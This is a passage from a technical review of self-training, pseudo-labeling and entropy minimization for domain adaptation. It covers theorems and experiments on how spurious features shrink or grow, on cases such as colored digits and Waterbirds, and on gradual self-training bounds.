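Entropy minimization and pseudo-labeling therefore take identical steps if the engineer refreshes the pseudo-labels after every step. Training continues to change a classifier that already agrees with all its pseudo-labels, because the gradient from each example still moves the weights toward a more confident prediction, with uncertain examples moving them the most.

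Engineers usually train for many epochs (passes through the data) before refreshing the labels, so the equivalence no longer holds exactly. Chen and colleagues split 300 epochs of training on colored digits into 3, 6 or 30 rounds of pseudo-labeling. All three schedules raised target accuracy, but entropy minimization reached higher accuracy in the same running time. In a simulation with normally distributed data, they compared entropy minimization with pseudo-labeling that used 50 epochs per round and discarded the least confident examples. Both methods raised target accuracy from 95.9% to 97.5%, the best possible, and reduced the two spurious weights from 0.33 to 0.

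### Two opposite effects on the spurious weight

Let m = w₁·x₁ be an example's signal score. Among examples with the same m, the spurious part adds σz to the score, where z is a standard normal variable and the standard deviation σ grows in proportion to the spurious weight. Their average loss is the average of exp(−|m + σz|) over z.

For a confident example, this variation, if equal in both directions, raises the expected loss, because moving a score from 3 to 2 adds 0.086 to the loss while moving it from 3 to 4 subtracts only 0.031. Gradient descent therefore shrinks the spurious weight. At the decision boundary, however, any movement away from a score of 0 makes the prediction more confident, so variation lowers the loss and the spurious weight grows.

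The table gives the expected loss for several signal scores, with the signal weight held fixed.

| Signal score m | Loss at σ = 0 | Loss at σ = 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.523 | −0.477 |
| 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.490 | −0.116 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.405 | +0.037 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.081 | +0.031 |

The change is zero at a signal score of about 0.8. The loss falls so much at the boundary that a few examples there can outweigh many confident ones. If every example has a signal score of either ±3 or 0, the spurious feature lowers the total loss once about 6% of the examples have a score of 0.

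The derivative that Chen and colleagues compute in their appendix simplifies to a compact rule:

dL/dσ = σ · ( L − 2f(0) )

Here f(0) is the density of the classifier's scores at zero. A density of 0.04 means, for example, that about 0.8% of the target examples have scores between −0.1 and 0.1. A gradient step shrinks the spurious weight if the average loss is more than twice this density, and enlarges it if the loss is less. This rule leaves out the rescaling that follows the step. Chen and colleagues prove that the step always lengthens the signal weights, so after rescaling the spurious weight can have less influence even if the step slightly enlarged it.

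### The theorem and its conditions

The main theorem of Chen and colleagues guarantees that the length of w₂ falls below any chosen ε after a number of steps on the order of log(1/ε), if the steps are small enough. With a finite sample, on the order of (1/ε⁴) log(1/δ) unlabeled examples are enough for this to hold with probability 1 − δ. Halving ε therefore takes only a fixed number of extra steps, but 16 times as many examples. The theorem has three conditions:

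- The signal parts form well-separated clusters. Viewed along any direction, each cluster must be log-concave, meaning that it has one peak and tails that fall off at least as fast as those of some normal distribution. It must also be log-smooth, which rules out abrupt changes in density. Some classifier that ignores the spurious feature must have a very low average loss.
- The source classifier must itself have a very low average loss on the target.
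- The source classifier must make limited use of the spurious feature. Its signal weights must have a length of at least 1/2, and σ² must be below a small constant, for which the paper suggests a value of about 0.03.

The condition on cluster shape is needed because a low average loss doesn't guarantee that the spurious weight will shrink. In one of the paper's counterexamples, most predictions are correct and extremely confident, but a small group of examples lies near the boundary. Suppose 99% of the signal scores are ±10 and 1% are 0, which gives an average loss of about 0.01. Raising σ from 0 to 1 adds 0.00003 to the loss through the confident majority but removes 0.005 through the boundary group, so the spurious weight grows. A more confident majority resists this growth less, because the gradient almost vanishes at high scores. With the majority at ±3, the boundary group had to be about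 6% of examples for the spurious weight to grow, but with the majority at ±10, about 0.006% is enough.

Log-concave, log-smooth clusters cannot have this shape, because they contain examples all the way from the confident ones to the boundary. As such a cluster moves away from the boundary, its density at the boundary falls faster than its average loss. If the two classes' scores are normally distributed around +3 and −3 with a standard deviation of 1, the average loss is 0.081 and 2f(0) is 0.009, so the step shrinks the spurious weight. If the centers are +1 and −1 instead, the average loss is 0.405 and 2f(0) is 0.484, so the step enlarges the weight.

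It matters that the classifier initially relies little on the spurious feature, because large spurious variation can push even confident examples across the boundary. In another of the paper's counterexamples, the most extreme case, the classifier ignores the signal, so every signal score is 0 and a larger spurious weight makes every prediction more confident. Less extreme reliance can also be harmful. At a signal score of 3, increasing spurious variation raises the loss until σ reaches about 2.75, then lowers it.

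A small example with one signal feature and one spurious feature shows why the starting point matters. The signal feature has a mean of +3 or −3, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 1. The spurious feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. The table gives the target error and average loss for five classifiers whose weights have length 1.

| Signal weight | Spurious weight | Target error | Average loss |
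|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.081 |
| 0.94 | 0.34 | 7% | 0.161 |
| 0.84 | 0.54 | 19% | 0.184 |
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 28% | 0.178 |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.154 |

The loss is highest in the third row and falls in both directions from there, so self-training can lower it by moving a classifier toward either the first row or the last. A source classifier with a 7% error moves toward the first row, and self-training removes nearly all its mistakes. One with a 28% error moves toward the last row, where it uses only the spurious feature and does no better than chance.

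If the spurious feature had a standard deviation of 1, like the signal, the loss would have no such peak. The total variation would be the same for any weights of length 1, and moving weight to the signal would always lower the loss. Training would then reach the best classifier from any start better than chance, and its mirror image from any start worse than chance. The mirror image has a signal weight of −1 and the same low loss, but an error of 99.9%. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) states as a lemma that entropy depends on the size of a score but not on its sign. Entropy minimization therefore cannot distinguish between two classifiers that are equally confident but give opposite labels to some of the target examples.

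The theorem's numerical limits are far stricter than these examples suggest they need to be. For clusters with a variance of 1, the formula in the appendix puts the permitted average loss below 10⁻¹⁰, which requires cluster centers more than 20 standard deviations from the boundary. The theorem also doesn't limit the final target error, because a classifier that has dropped the spurious feature may still weight its signal features badly. A second theorem guarantees the best possible classifier when each class has a single, normally distributed signal feature. With all variances equal to 1 and weights of length 1, it allows a starting error of only about 0.6%, although any start better than chance would succeed in that case. The theorems therefore establish that the mechanism works, but an engineer can't use them to determine how accurate a source classifier needs to be.

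### Colored digits and celebrity photographs

Chen and colleagues tested the idea with neural networks, which the theorems do not cover. To make the colored digits, they copied each MNIST image into two color channels and set the balance between the channels. In the ten-class source data, the color matched the digit with probability 0.95 or 0.97 and was random otherwise. In the target data, it was always random. In a two-class version, the label was whether the digit was below 5, and the link between color and label was weaker.

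The third dataset was CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and the task was to predict gender. The source contained 1,250 blond men and 1,749 women who were not blond, so hair color predicted gender perfectly. The target contained about 57,000 unlabeled photographs with the original dataset's mix of hair colors. The table gives target accuracy in percent.

| Task | Source classifier | After self-training |
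|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 81 | 88 |
| Two-class colored digits | 94 | 96 |
| Ten-class colored digits, correlation 0.95 | 82 | 91 |
| Ten-class colored digits, correlation 0.97 | 72 | 67 |

Accuracy rose on three tasks and fell on the one whose source classifier was least accurate on the target, as the theory suggests. That classifier was 98% accurate on held-out source data, so high source accuracy did not rule out failure. Longer training cannot explain the drop, because the harmful run lasted 50 epochs and the successful run at a correlation of 0.95 lasted 300. Raising the correlation from 0.95 to 0.97 made the source classifier both less accurate on the target and more dependent on color, so the experiment cannot show which change caused the failure.

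CelebA is a looser test of the theory. Hair color and gender are correlated in the target, though less than in the source, so the independence assumption does not hold. Chen and colleagues also kept training on the labeled source photographs during self-training, which their theorem does not cover. Even so, self-training made the expected corrections. A random sample of the corrected photographs showed mostly blond women, men who were not blond, and people with hats or irregular hairstyles.

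The closest test of the mechanism used the two-class digits. For each of 10,000 gray test images, Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 random colors and recorded the mean and standard deviation of the network's scores before and after self-training. They counted an image as explained by the theory if its mean score kept its sign and moved further from zero while the standard deviation shrank. Of the 10,000 images, 9,251 met this criterion.

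The 93% figure overstates how well the theory explains the corrections, because self-training changed whether the prediction was correct on only 435 images. It corrected 349 of them, and 271 of those (78%) fit the theory. The other 86 went from correct to wrong, and 45 of those (52%) fit.

Reducing the effect of color can cause new errors as well as corrections. If the network classifies a shape correctly in most colors, the change corrects images whose color had misled the network. If the network misclassifies the shape in most colors, the change causes errors on images that it had classified correctly only because of their color. Self-training improved accuracy here because the first kind of image was about four times as common as the second.

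### Extensions of the proof

*Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models* (Frei, Zou and colleagues, 2021) proves a stronger result for a more symmetrical problem. The data form two clusters, one per class, each spherically symmetric around its center. If the starting classifier's error is below a fixed constant, self-training comes within ε of the lowest possible error using on the order of d/ε² unlabeled examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the dimension of the data. If the clusters are far enough apart, ordinary training on a number of labeled examples proportional to d can produce the starting classifier.

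This result confirms that self-training can turn a fairly good classifier into a nearly optimal one, and it covers many cluster distributions besides the normal. But it assumes round clusters, which have equal variance in every direction, so it excludes the case in the five-row table, where a high-variance spurious feature created a second, bad solution. The theorem of Chen and colleagues allows such features. The constant of Frei and colleagues is also so small that, for normal clusters, their formula permits a starting error of at most about 0.16%.

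*Towards Understanding GD with Hard and Conjugate Pseudo-labels for Test-Time Adaptation* (Wang and Wibisono, 2022) shows that rescaling is not essential for two normal clusters with equal variance in every direction. With the loss exp(−|t|) and no rescaling, gradient descent converges to the best direction from any starting classifier that does better than chance, though only at a logarithmic rate. The weight on the signal grows without limit, so the other weights matter less and less.

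The choice of loss matters. Wang and Wibisono also studied the square loss ½(ŷ − w·x)², which pulls every score toward +1 or −1 and therefore penalizes overconfident scores. In their counterexample, all inputs lie exactly at the two cluster centers. The signal weight stops growing once the scores reach ±1, and the other weights never change because the inputs do not vary in those directions, so the classifier keeps its initial dependence on irrelevant features. Replacing the hard labels with a type of soft label, which for this loss is the current score, removes the limit on the signal weight and restores convergence.

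### Tests where low entropy is misleading

Most methods that adapt a model continually during use are still based on entropy minimization, according to the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), which also cites work on collapse under repeated updates. One such method, Tent, updates a model on batches of test images as they arrive. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) tested Tent on a version of colored MNIST and on Waterbirds, where the task is to classify birds and the background is the spurious feature. Each dataset has four groups, one for each combination of class and spurious feature. The table gives target accuracy in percent.

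| Dataset | Measure | Source model | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Average | 63.4 | 57.1 |
| Colored MNIST | Worst group | 20.1 | 9.8 |
| Waterbirds | Average | 83.2 | 83.0 |
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 64.9 | 54.1 |

The colored MNIST result fits the theory of Chen and colleagues, because the source model was only 13 points better than guessing. The Waterbirds result is harder to reconcile with it. The source model's average accuracy was 83.2%, similar to that of the source models on CelebA and the ten-class digits, where self-training succeeded, yet accuracy in the worst group fell by almost 11 points. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different networks and training schedules, but it suggests that decent average accuracy is not enough for self-training to succeed if the errors are concentrated in one group.

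Low entropy was a particularly poor indicator of accuracy in that group. The quarter of its images with the lowest entropy had the lowest accuracy. Heat maps of the network's decisions showed that confident mistakes depended more on the background than confident correct predictions did. Keeping only confident pseudo-labels would therefore favor incorrect ones.

The same paper derives a condition for harm in a linear classifier. An example is harmful if an entropy step on it narrows the gap between the average scores of the two classes, which happens when

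ŷ · Σ vᵢ(x) · ( average of vᵢ in class +1 − average of vᵢ in class −1 ) < 0

where vᵢ(x) is the value of feature i, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the averages are over the target. A feature that is independent of the label has the same average in both classes and adds nothing to the sum. A feature whose correlation with the label has reversed can make the sum negative, even for a very confident prediction. The condition measures only the gap between the classes, whereas the mechanism of Chen and colleagues acts through the variation within each class, so it does not contradict their theorem.

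The paper's remedy, DeYO, requires extra knowledge about which features are signals. It cuts an image into patches, shuffles them to destroy the object's shape, and measures how far the probability of the pseudo-label falls. A large enough fall means the prediction depends on shape, so the model trains only on examples that have both this fall and low entropy. Worst-group accuracy rose to 67.4% on colored MNIST and 73.9% on Waterbirds. DualTTA, the method in *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), achieved higher average accuracy than DeYO, by 4.5 percentage points on colored MNIST and 1.4 on Waterbirds.

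Removing a spurious feature may be the wrong aim if its correlation with the label has changed but is still informative. *Beyond Invariance* (2022) instead estimates how often each combination of label and spurious feature occurs in the target, using batches of 64 or 512 unlabeled examples, and adjusts the predictions to match. If most red digits were below 5 in the source but most are above 5 in the target, the adjusted classifier can treat red as evidence that a digit is above 5.

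## When self-training strengthens a spurious feature

The theorem of Chen and colleagues requires that the starting classifier rely little on the spurious feature and that the feature be unrelated to the label in the target data. An engineer may be unable to meet these requirements. If the classifier relies heavily on the feature, its pseudo-labels correlate with the feature even where the true labels do not, and a student trained on them learns to rely on it more. If the feature also correlates with the label in the target data, it predicts the true labels almost as well as the signal does, and few examples can show that it is spurious.

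### How pseudo-labels create a correlation

Suppose a classifier must tell cows from camels in 1,000 unlabeled photographs, 500 of each animal. The majority group contains cows on grass and camels on sand, and the minority group contains cows on sand and camels on grass. The teacher relies mostly on the background, so it labels 98% of the majority correctly but only 40% of the minority. The table shows its pseudo-labels for two sizes of the minority group. A label matches the background if it is "cow" on grass or "camel" on sand.

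| | Minority share 5% | Minority share 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Majority photographs labeled right / wrong | 931 / 19 | 490 / 10 |
| Minority photographs labeled right / wrong | 20 / 30 | 200 / 300 |
| Teacher's error | 4.9% | 31% |
| True labels that match the background | 95% | 50% |
| Pseudo-labels that match the background | 96.1% | 79% |
| Pseudo-labels that match the animal | 95.1% | 69% |

In the balanced set, the background carries no information about the animal, yet it predicts 79% of the pseudo-labels. In both sets, a student that looks only at the background fits the pseudo-labels better than one that looks only at the animal. If the student learns to predict from the background alone, its error on the minority rises from 60% to 100%. Overall error rises from 31% to 50% in the balanced set but only from 4.9% to 5% in the other set, so when the minority is small, average accuracy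 can barely change even though minority error rises sharply.

Background and animal point to the same label on every majority photograph, so only the minority can separate the two rules:

(share of pseudo-labels matching the animal) − (share matching the background) = η(2a − 1)

Here η is the minority share and a is the teacher's accuracy on the minority. Which rule fits better depends only on whether a is above one half, and η determines by how much. A teacher with 80% accuracy on the minority would give the animal a lead of 3 points at a share of 5% and 30 points at a share of 50%. Adding minority examples therefore strengthens whichever rule the teacher already favors. (Real students can combine the two features, and they may prefer the one that is easier to learn.)

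### A model in which self-training needs pretraining first

Garg and colleagues used a small linear model to study how a poor starting point affects self-training. Each input has a signal part, which equals +γ or −γ along one direction depending on the class, and d spurious coordinates. In the source data, every spurious coordinate equals the label, +1 or −1. In the target data, the spurious coordinates are independent of the label and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. In their running example, γ is 0.5, σ is 1 and d is 20.

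The source-trained classifier weights the signal and spurious directions in the ratio γ to √d, or 0.5 to 4.5. Its accuracy on the target is Φ(γ²/(σ√d)), or 52%. Self-training uses the same loss and rescaling as Chen and colleagues' analysis. A classifier that uses only the signal has scores of ±0.5 and a loss of 0.61. One that uses only the spurious direction has widely spread scores and a lower average loss of 0.52, although its predictions are no better than chance. Self-training therefore moves toward the spurious direction. If γ were 1, the signal classifier's loss would be 0.37, and self-training would move toward the signal instead.

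Garg and colleagues prove that self-training ends with accuracy near 50% if σ is at least 1 and γ is less than half of σ, and near 100% if γ is at least σ. The running example lies on the boundary of the first condition, and in their simulation self-training did slightly worse than the source classifier.

Contrastive pretraining on unlabeled data from both domains gives self-training a better starting point. The augmentation multiplies each coordinate by its own random number between 0 and 1. In the target, where the spurious coordinates already vary independently, this adds noise along the spurious direction, and the contrastive loss discourages noisy features. In the source, the spurious coordinates move together and the augmentation adds little noise, so pretraining doesn't remove them entirely. The encoder learns two useful features, the first with a substantial spurious component and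 the second dominated by the signal.

A classifier trained on source labels relies mainly on the first feature, so its target accuracy improves but remains well below the best possible. Self-training from this classifier shifts weight to the second feature, which separates the target classes by a wider margin, and raises accuracy to nearly 100%. Neither pretraining nor self-training achieves this alone. The proof assumes a large σ and an augmentation suited to the signal direction, so the evidence for the running example is the simulation.

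### Eight shifts, with and without pretraining

Garg and colleagues then tested the combination on image datasets, using SwAV for pretraining, FixMatch for self-training, and the same training protocol as in their ENTITY-30 test. The table gives target accuracy in percent. The last column shows how many points self-training added to pretraining in a separate experiment without a shift, in which 10% of the training images kept their labels.

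| Dataset | Source training only | Self-training | Pretraining | Both | Gain without a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 60.3 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 82.2 | 0.9 |
| Nonliving-26 | 45.5 | 56.8 | 57.0 | 62.2 | 1.4 |
| ENTITY-13 | 68.3 | 77.9 | 76.6 | 81.8 | 0.5 |
| ENTITY-30 | 55.8 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 0.7 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 56.5 | 56.8 | 61.8 | 65.3 | 1.4 |
| VisDA (synthetic to real images) | 20.9 | 38.0 | 63.5 | 70.1 | 0.0 |
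| Office-Home | 9.5 | 10.5 | 22.6 | 27.1 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 → CINIC-10 | 74.3 | 78.2 | 77.5 | 79.9 | 1.3 |
| Average | 48.9 | 57.0 | 62.4 | 67.6 | 0.8 |

Combining self-training with pretraining worked best on all eight datasets. Garg and colleagues describe its lead over the better single method as 3 to 8 points, though on CIFAR-10 → CINIC-10 the lead was only 1.8 points. Self-training alone also helped on all eight, so these datasets do not reproduce the failure in the linear model. The closest cases are FMoW and Office-Home, where self-training added 1 point or less to source training but 3.5 and 4.5 points to pretraining.

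Self-training added an average of 5.2 points to pretraining under a shift, but only 0.8 points without one. Garg and colleagues explain that training on source labels favors features that predict the class only in the source, which self-training can correct. When the labels come from the same distribution as the test data, even a small number may be enough for the classifier to pick out the right features, leaving self-training little to correct. Without a shift, self-training added little even on Office-Home and FMoW, where accuracy was only about 50% and 43%, so a lack of room for improvement can't fully explain the small gains.

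In a further test that supports this account, Garg and colleagues froze each trained network and fitted two new linear classifiers to its features, one with source labels and one with target labels. The target-label classifier shows how accurate a linear classifier on those features could be. Pretraining raised its accuracy by about 14 points, while self-training hardly changed it. Self-training instead raised the accuracy of the source-label classifier, so it mainly made the existing features easier to use across the shift. The gap between the two classifiers also shows that pretrained features transfer less fully than the theories of Shen and colleagues and HaoChen and colleagues might suggest.

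The benefit of self-training depends on how it updates the encoder. Garg and colleagues also tried a deep network on the artificial data and let self-training update all its layers. Accuracy could then fall more than 10 points below that of pretraining alone, because the network memorized confident but wrong pseudo-labels and came to depend more on the spurious feature. FixMatch-style augmentations helped prevent this.

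### Group shares in labeled and unlabeled data

In Garg and colleagues' model, the spurious feature is pure noise in the target data. Liu and colleagues let the minority group's share vary in both the labeled and the unlabeled data. Their theory concerns numerical predictions, where a core feature determines the correct value and a second feature differs between the majority and minority groups. The strong student's representation separates the two features better than the weak teacher's, which mixes them heavily.

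The result is simplest when teacher and student encode the group in unrelated ways and unlabeled data are unlimited. The amount by which the student's error is lower than the teacher's is then proportional to

(p − 1) + M · [ (η_t − η_ℓ)² − (η_u − η_ℓ)² ]

where η_ℓ, η_u and η_t are the minority shares in the labeled, unlabeled and test data. The number of directions in which the teacher encodes the group is p − 1, and M is the squared distance between the groups in those directions, relative to the variance within a group.

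Suppose the teacher learned from data with a 5% minority, the test data are balanced, M is 10 and p is 2. In the formula's units, the teacher's error is 4.0. The student's error is 1.0 if the unlabeled data also have a 5% minority and 3.0 if they are balanced. Balancing the unlabeled data therefore triples the student's error, even though it makes them more like the test data.

The teacher's predictions are most reliable, on average, for the mix of groups in its own training data, just as a fitted line is most precise near the average of the data used to fit it. A student that cannot represent the teacher's group-dependent errors learns their average over the unlabeled data. This average is smallest when the unlabeled data has the same mix of groups as the teacher's training data.

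The direction of this effect is better established than its size. Liu and colleagues define the group feature as a mixture of two groups, but their derivation leaves out the variance between the groups. Including it replaces M with M/(1 + η_ℓ(1 − η_ℓ)M) when the student cannot detect the groups. In their example of a student that does worse than its teacher, η_ℓ = 0.4, η_u = 0.1 and M must be above 12.5, but the corrected value cannot exceed 4.2. They report simulations that match the published formula, so the discrepancy may come from how they describe the model.

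Experiments with image classifiers provide better evidence. Liu and colleagues paired five pretrained networks as teachers and students and trained only the final layer of each. They used Waterbirds and three other datasets: BFFHQ, where age correlates with gender; ImageNet-9, where objects correlate with backgrounds; and BG-COCO, which they built from cats and dogs in indoor and outdoor scenes. The original minority shares were between 0 and 5%, and the test sets were balanced.

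When the teacher was trained on balanced data, the student gained more over its teacher as the minority share of the unlabeled data grew. When the teacher was trained on the original imbalanced data, the gain was positive at the original minority share but fell as the unlabeled data became more balanced. The student's accuracy also fell, since the teacher and test set stayed the same. Both average and worst-group accuracy followed this pattern.

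The cow and camel example predicts the same pattern, but there the teacher is wrong because it learned the background rule. In the theory of Liu and colleagues, the teacher is wrong only because its labeled sample is finite and noisy. With unlimited labeled data, its predictions would not depend on the group. The experiments do not show which kind of error mattered more.

### Confidence as a filter

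Liu and colleagues' remedy, retraining the student on its most confident examples, still uses the teacher's labels, but a different loss limits the influence of those the student finds implausible:

loss = (1 − P^q) / q

where P is the probability the student gives the teacher's label and q lies between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes the usual loss, −log P. A label that the student considers only 1% likely costs 4.6 under the usual loss but 1.8 with q = 0.5.

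Retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, model pair and group shares. The mean improvements over the first student were 7.0% on Waterbirds, 4.3% on BFFHQ, 7.5% on BG-COCO and 11.7% on ImageNet-9. These are relative figures, so an increase from 80% to 84% would count as 5%. Worst-group accuracy improved by 21.1%, 3.8% and 7.7% on the first three datasets (ImageNet-9 has no clearly defined worst group). The three combinations in which average accuracy did not improve all had a biased teacher and balanced unlabeled data.

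In the same setting, selecting confident examples mattered more than changing the loss. On Waterbirds, retraining on all examples instead of only the confident ones lowered worst-group accuracy by 8.6 points, while returning to the usual loss lowered it by 2.4. Liu and colleagues found that the confidence filter removes a larger fraction of the minority than of the majority, which brings the mix of unlabeled examples closer to that of the teacher's training data. The method therefore helps the minority partly by training on fewer minority examples, many of which may have wrong labels.

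The confident mistakes in the worst group of Waterbirds are a reason to distrust this filter. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* also tested EATA and SAR, which adapt a model during use by training only on low-entropy images. The table compares their accuracy, in percent, with that of Tent, which trains on every image. ImageNet-C consists of photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions.

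| Method | ImageNet-C, average | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0 | 83.2 | 64.9 |
| Tent | 43.1 | 83.0 | 54.1 |
| EATA | 47.8 | 82.4 | 52.4 |
| SAR | 43.9 | 82.6 | 53.4 |

EATA and SAR, which filter samples by entropy, did better than Tent on corrupted photographs but slightly worse on Waterbirds, where all three methods fell more than 10 points below the source model in the worst group. EATA and SAR differ from Tent in other ways too, so the table does not isolate the effect of the filter, but it shows that entropy selection does not protect a model from a spurious feature. Despite its agreement check, SENTRY lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 60.9% while raising average accuracy to 85.8%.

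Selecting low-entropy examples can favor the majority overall but still favor wrong labels within the minority. In the balanced cow and camel set, the background's lead over the animal is 10 points. Suppose a filter keeps 400 majority photographs and 100 minority ones. If 60 of the minority photographs have wrong labels, as before, the lead falls to 4 points. If 80 do, it rises to 12, even though the minority share has dropped from 50% to 20%. The filter helps only if it reduces the minority share enough to outweigh the increase in the minority's error rate.

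*Adapt in the Wild* (2025) extends SAR with a regularizer on the features and still filters out high-entropy images. The filter is meant to avoid the large gradients that can make a model collapse, but an image can have a small gradient even when the background makes the model confidently wrong about it.

### Whether more unlabeled data removes the bias

A larger unlabeled set does not by itself remove a teacher's bias, even if it includes more unusual examples that go against the misleading correlation. With ten times as many photographs from the same mix, the teacher would produce ten times as many wrong labels, and the percentages in the first table would not change. In the formula of Liu and colleagues, unlimited unlabeled data remove the student's sampling noise but not the penalty for mismatched group shares.

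A larger unlabeled set can also outweigh correct labels. In the balanced example, wrong labels outnumber right ones by 100 in the minority group, so a little over 100 more correctly labeled minority photographs would make the animal the better predictor. With ten times as many unlabeled photographs, it would take over 1,000. *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (2025) describes this problem when trusted labels from a minority group are scarce, and builds on methods that correct the training objective for pseudo-label bias. Under distribution shift, however, labeled source examples may not show how biased the pseudo-labels are on the target.

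Bias can also accumulate over repeated updates. *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) analyzes FixMatch when some classes have far more labeled examples than others. Each update passes a little of this imbalance into the pseudo-labels, and eventually the classifier can predict the majority class regardless of the true label. The analysis concerns class sizes, but a spurious feature can enter the pseudo-labels in the same way.

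Diversity helps when the teacher is already right on most of the unusual examples. The rule η(2a − 1) then favors the signal, and experiments by Liu and colleagues with balanced teachers are consistent with this. To check whether the teacher is accurate enough, an engineer needs true labels for a sample of the minority group, but may not be able to identify that group without labels.

Diverse data are also useful before any pseudo-labels exist. In the model of Garg and colleagues, high variance in the target's spurious feature helps contrastive pretraining favor the signal but makes self-training from the source classifier fail, so the order in which an engineer uses the data matters. Their image experiments also suggest including target images in pretraining. Pretraining on source images alone and then self-training on the target gave about the same average accuracy as pretraining on both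 domains without self-training. Both were roughly 5 points less accurate than pretraining on both domains and then self-training.

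## Large shifts taken in one step or in several small ones

In a simple example, two clusters sit on opposite sides of a circle, with the positive class at the top and the negative class at the bottom, and a source classifier separates them with a horizontal boundary. The clusters then rotate around the circle in six 30-degree steps and swap places. If they have the same size and shape, the unlabeled target data look exactly like the source data, and the source classifier confidently mislabels every example. Direct adaptation leaves these errors in place because the wrong pseudo-labels fit the data perfectly. No other method could detect the swap from the source and target data alone, since both datasets would look the same if nothing had moved. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves more generally that, even with full knowledge of the source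 distribution and the target inputs, one can estimate an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if assumptions about the shift determine the target labels.

With data from the steps in between, self-training can follow the swap. After the first 30 degrees, both clusters are still on their original sides of the boundary, so the source classifier labels them correctly. A student trained on those labels can place its boundary midway between the clusters' new positions, which prepares it for the next 30 degrees. After six rounds the boundary is horizontal again, with the labels reversed. This procedure is called gradual self-training, in which each domain's student becomes the teacher for the next. It works here because no single step carries a cluster across the current boundary, as a jump of more than 90 degrees would.

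### A perfect source classifier that fails after two shifts

Kumar and colleagues give an even smaller example, in which each domain has one positive and one negative point.

| Domain | Positive example | Negative example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Intermediate | (1, 1/3) | (−1, −1/3) |
| Target | (1, −1/3) | (−1, 1/3) |

The source classifier predicts the sign of the second coordinate. It has zero loss on the source, but after two shifts it misclassifies both target points, giving the maximum loss of 1. A student trained directly on the target can fit the wrong pseudo-labels perfectly, for example by predicting the opposite sign of the first coordinate, so its loss is also 1. The layout resembles the square example of Johansson and colleagues, with one domain added between source and target.

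That extra domain prevents the failure. The source classifier labels both intermediate points correctly, but with scores of only ±1/3. A student whose weight vector has length at most 1 can reach scores of ±1 on these points only if its first weight is at least 0.8 and its second is at most 0.6. Any student with such weights labels both target points correctly.

Kumar and colleagues describe the error of direct adaptation in such settings as unbounded, meaning that their assumptions do not guarantee an error rate below 100%. Direct adaptation can still succeed in a particular case. If the source classifier had used the first coordinate, it would have been right in all three domains without any adaptation.

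### Measuring the shift against the margin

The theorem of Kumar and colleagues concerns linear classifiers with the score w·x + b, where the weights w have a length of at most R. This limit gives the classifier a margin of 1/R, because an example can have a score of 1 or more only if it lies at least that far from the boundary. The loss, called the ramp loss, depends on m, the score multiplied by the true label (+1 or −1):

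r(m) = min{ max{ 1 − m, 0 }, 1 }

The loss is 1 for a wrong prediction, 0 for a correct prediction outside the margin, and between 0 and 1 for a correct prediction inside it. The average loss is therefore at least as large as the error rate.

The size of the shift is the Wasserstein-infinity distance. Suppose one turns distribution P into distribution Q by moving the examples of P to new positions. Then

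W∞(P, Q) = the smallest possible value, over all ways of doing this, of the longest distance that any example moves

W∞ is sensitive to outliers. If 999 of 1,000 examples must move by 0.1 and one must move by 10, W∞ is 10, although the average distance is about 0.11. Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, point out that a few outliers can make W∞ unbounded even when measures based on average distances stay small.

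Kumar and colleagues compute W∞ separately for the positive and negative examples and call the larger value ρ. Measuring each class separately builds in a strong assumption about the labels. In the rotating example, it implies that a cluster keeps its label as it moves. Suppose the true label depended on position, so that everything above the horizontal line was always positive. The unlabeled data would be identical at every step, but the source classifier would be perfect without adaptation, and gradual self-training would end with every label wrong. The theorem excludes this case because a cluster that crossed the line would change class, and the positive examples would move to the other side of the circle in one step, making ρ large.

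### The bound for one step and for several

Let P be one domain and Q the next. If ρ is smaller than the margin 1/R and the class proportions stay the same, then with probability at least 1 − δ

student's loss on Q ≤ 2/(1 − ρR) · (teacher's loss on P) + α* + ( 4BR + √(2 log(2/δ)) ) / √n

Here α* is the lowest loss any allowed classifier has on Q, n is the number of unlabeled examples from Q, and B² is an upper limit on the average squared length of an input. The product ρR is the shift as a fraction of the margin. The last term is the sampling error, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

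The proof starts from the fact that moving an example by ρ changes its score by at most ρR. The teacher can therefore mislabel an example after the shift only if its margin m was at most ρR before, which means the example already had a loss of at least 1 − ρR. If the teacher's average loss was 1% and ρR is 0.5, such examples make up at most 2% of the data, so at least 98% of the pseudo-labels are correct. The best classifier for Q then has a loss of at most α* + 2% on the pseudo-labels, and the student, which minimizes that loss, does no worse apart from sampling error. Replacing the pseudo-labels with the true labels adds at most another 2%, so the student's loss on Q is at most α* + 4%, plus the sampling error.

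Over T steps, the errors compound. Kumar and colleagues simplify the result to

target loss ≤ ( 2/(1 − ρR) )^(T+1) · ( source loss + sampling error )

assuming that every domain has a classifier with a loss no greater than the source loss. The table shows what this gives for a source loss of 1%, two steps and no sampling error. The simplified formula is loose, so the last two columns show the tighter results of applying the one-step theorem twice.

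| Shift as a fraction of the margin, ρR | Factor per step | Simplified bound | One-step theorem twice, α* = 1% | One-step theorem twice, α* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 11% | 8.2% | 4.9% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 64% | 21% | 16% |

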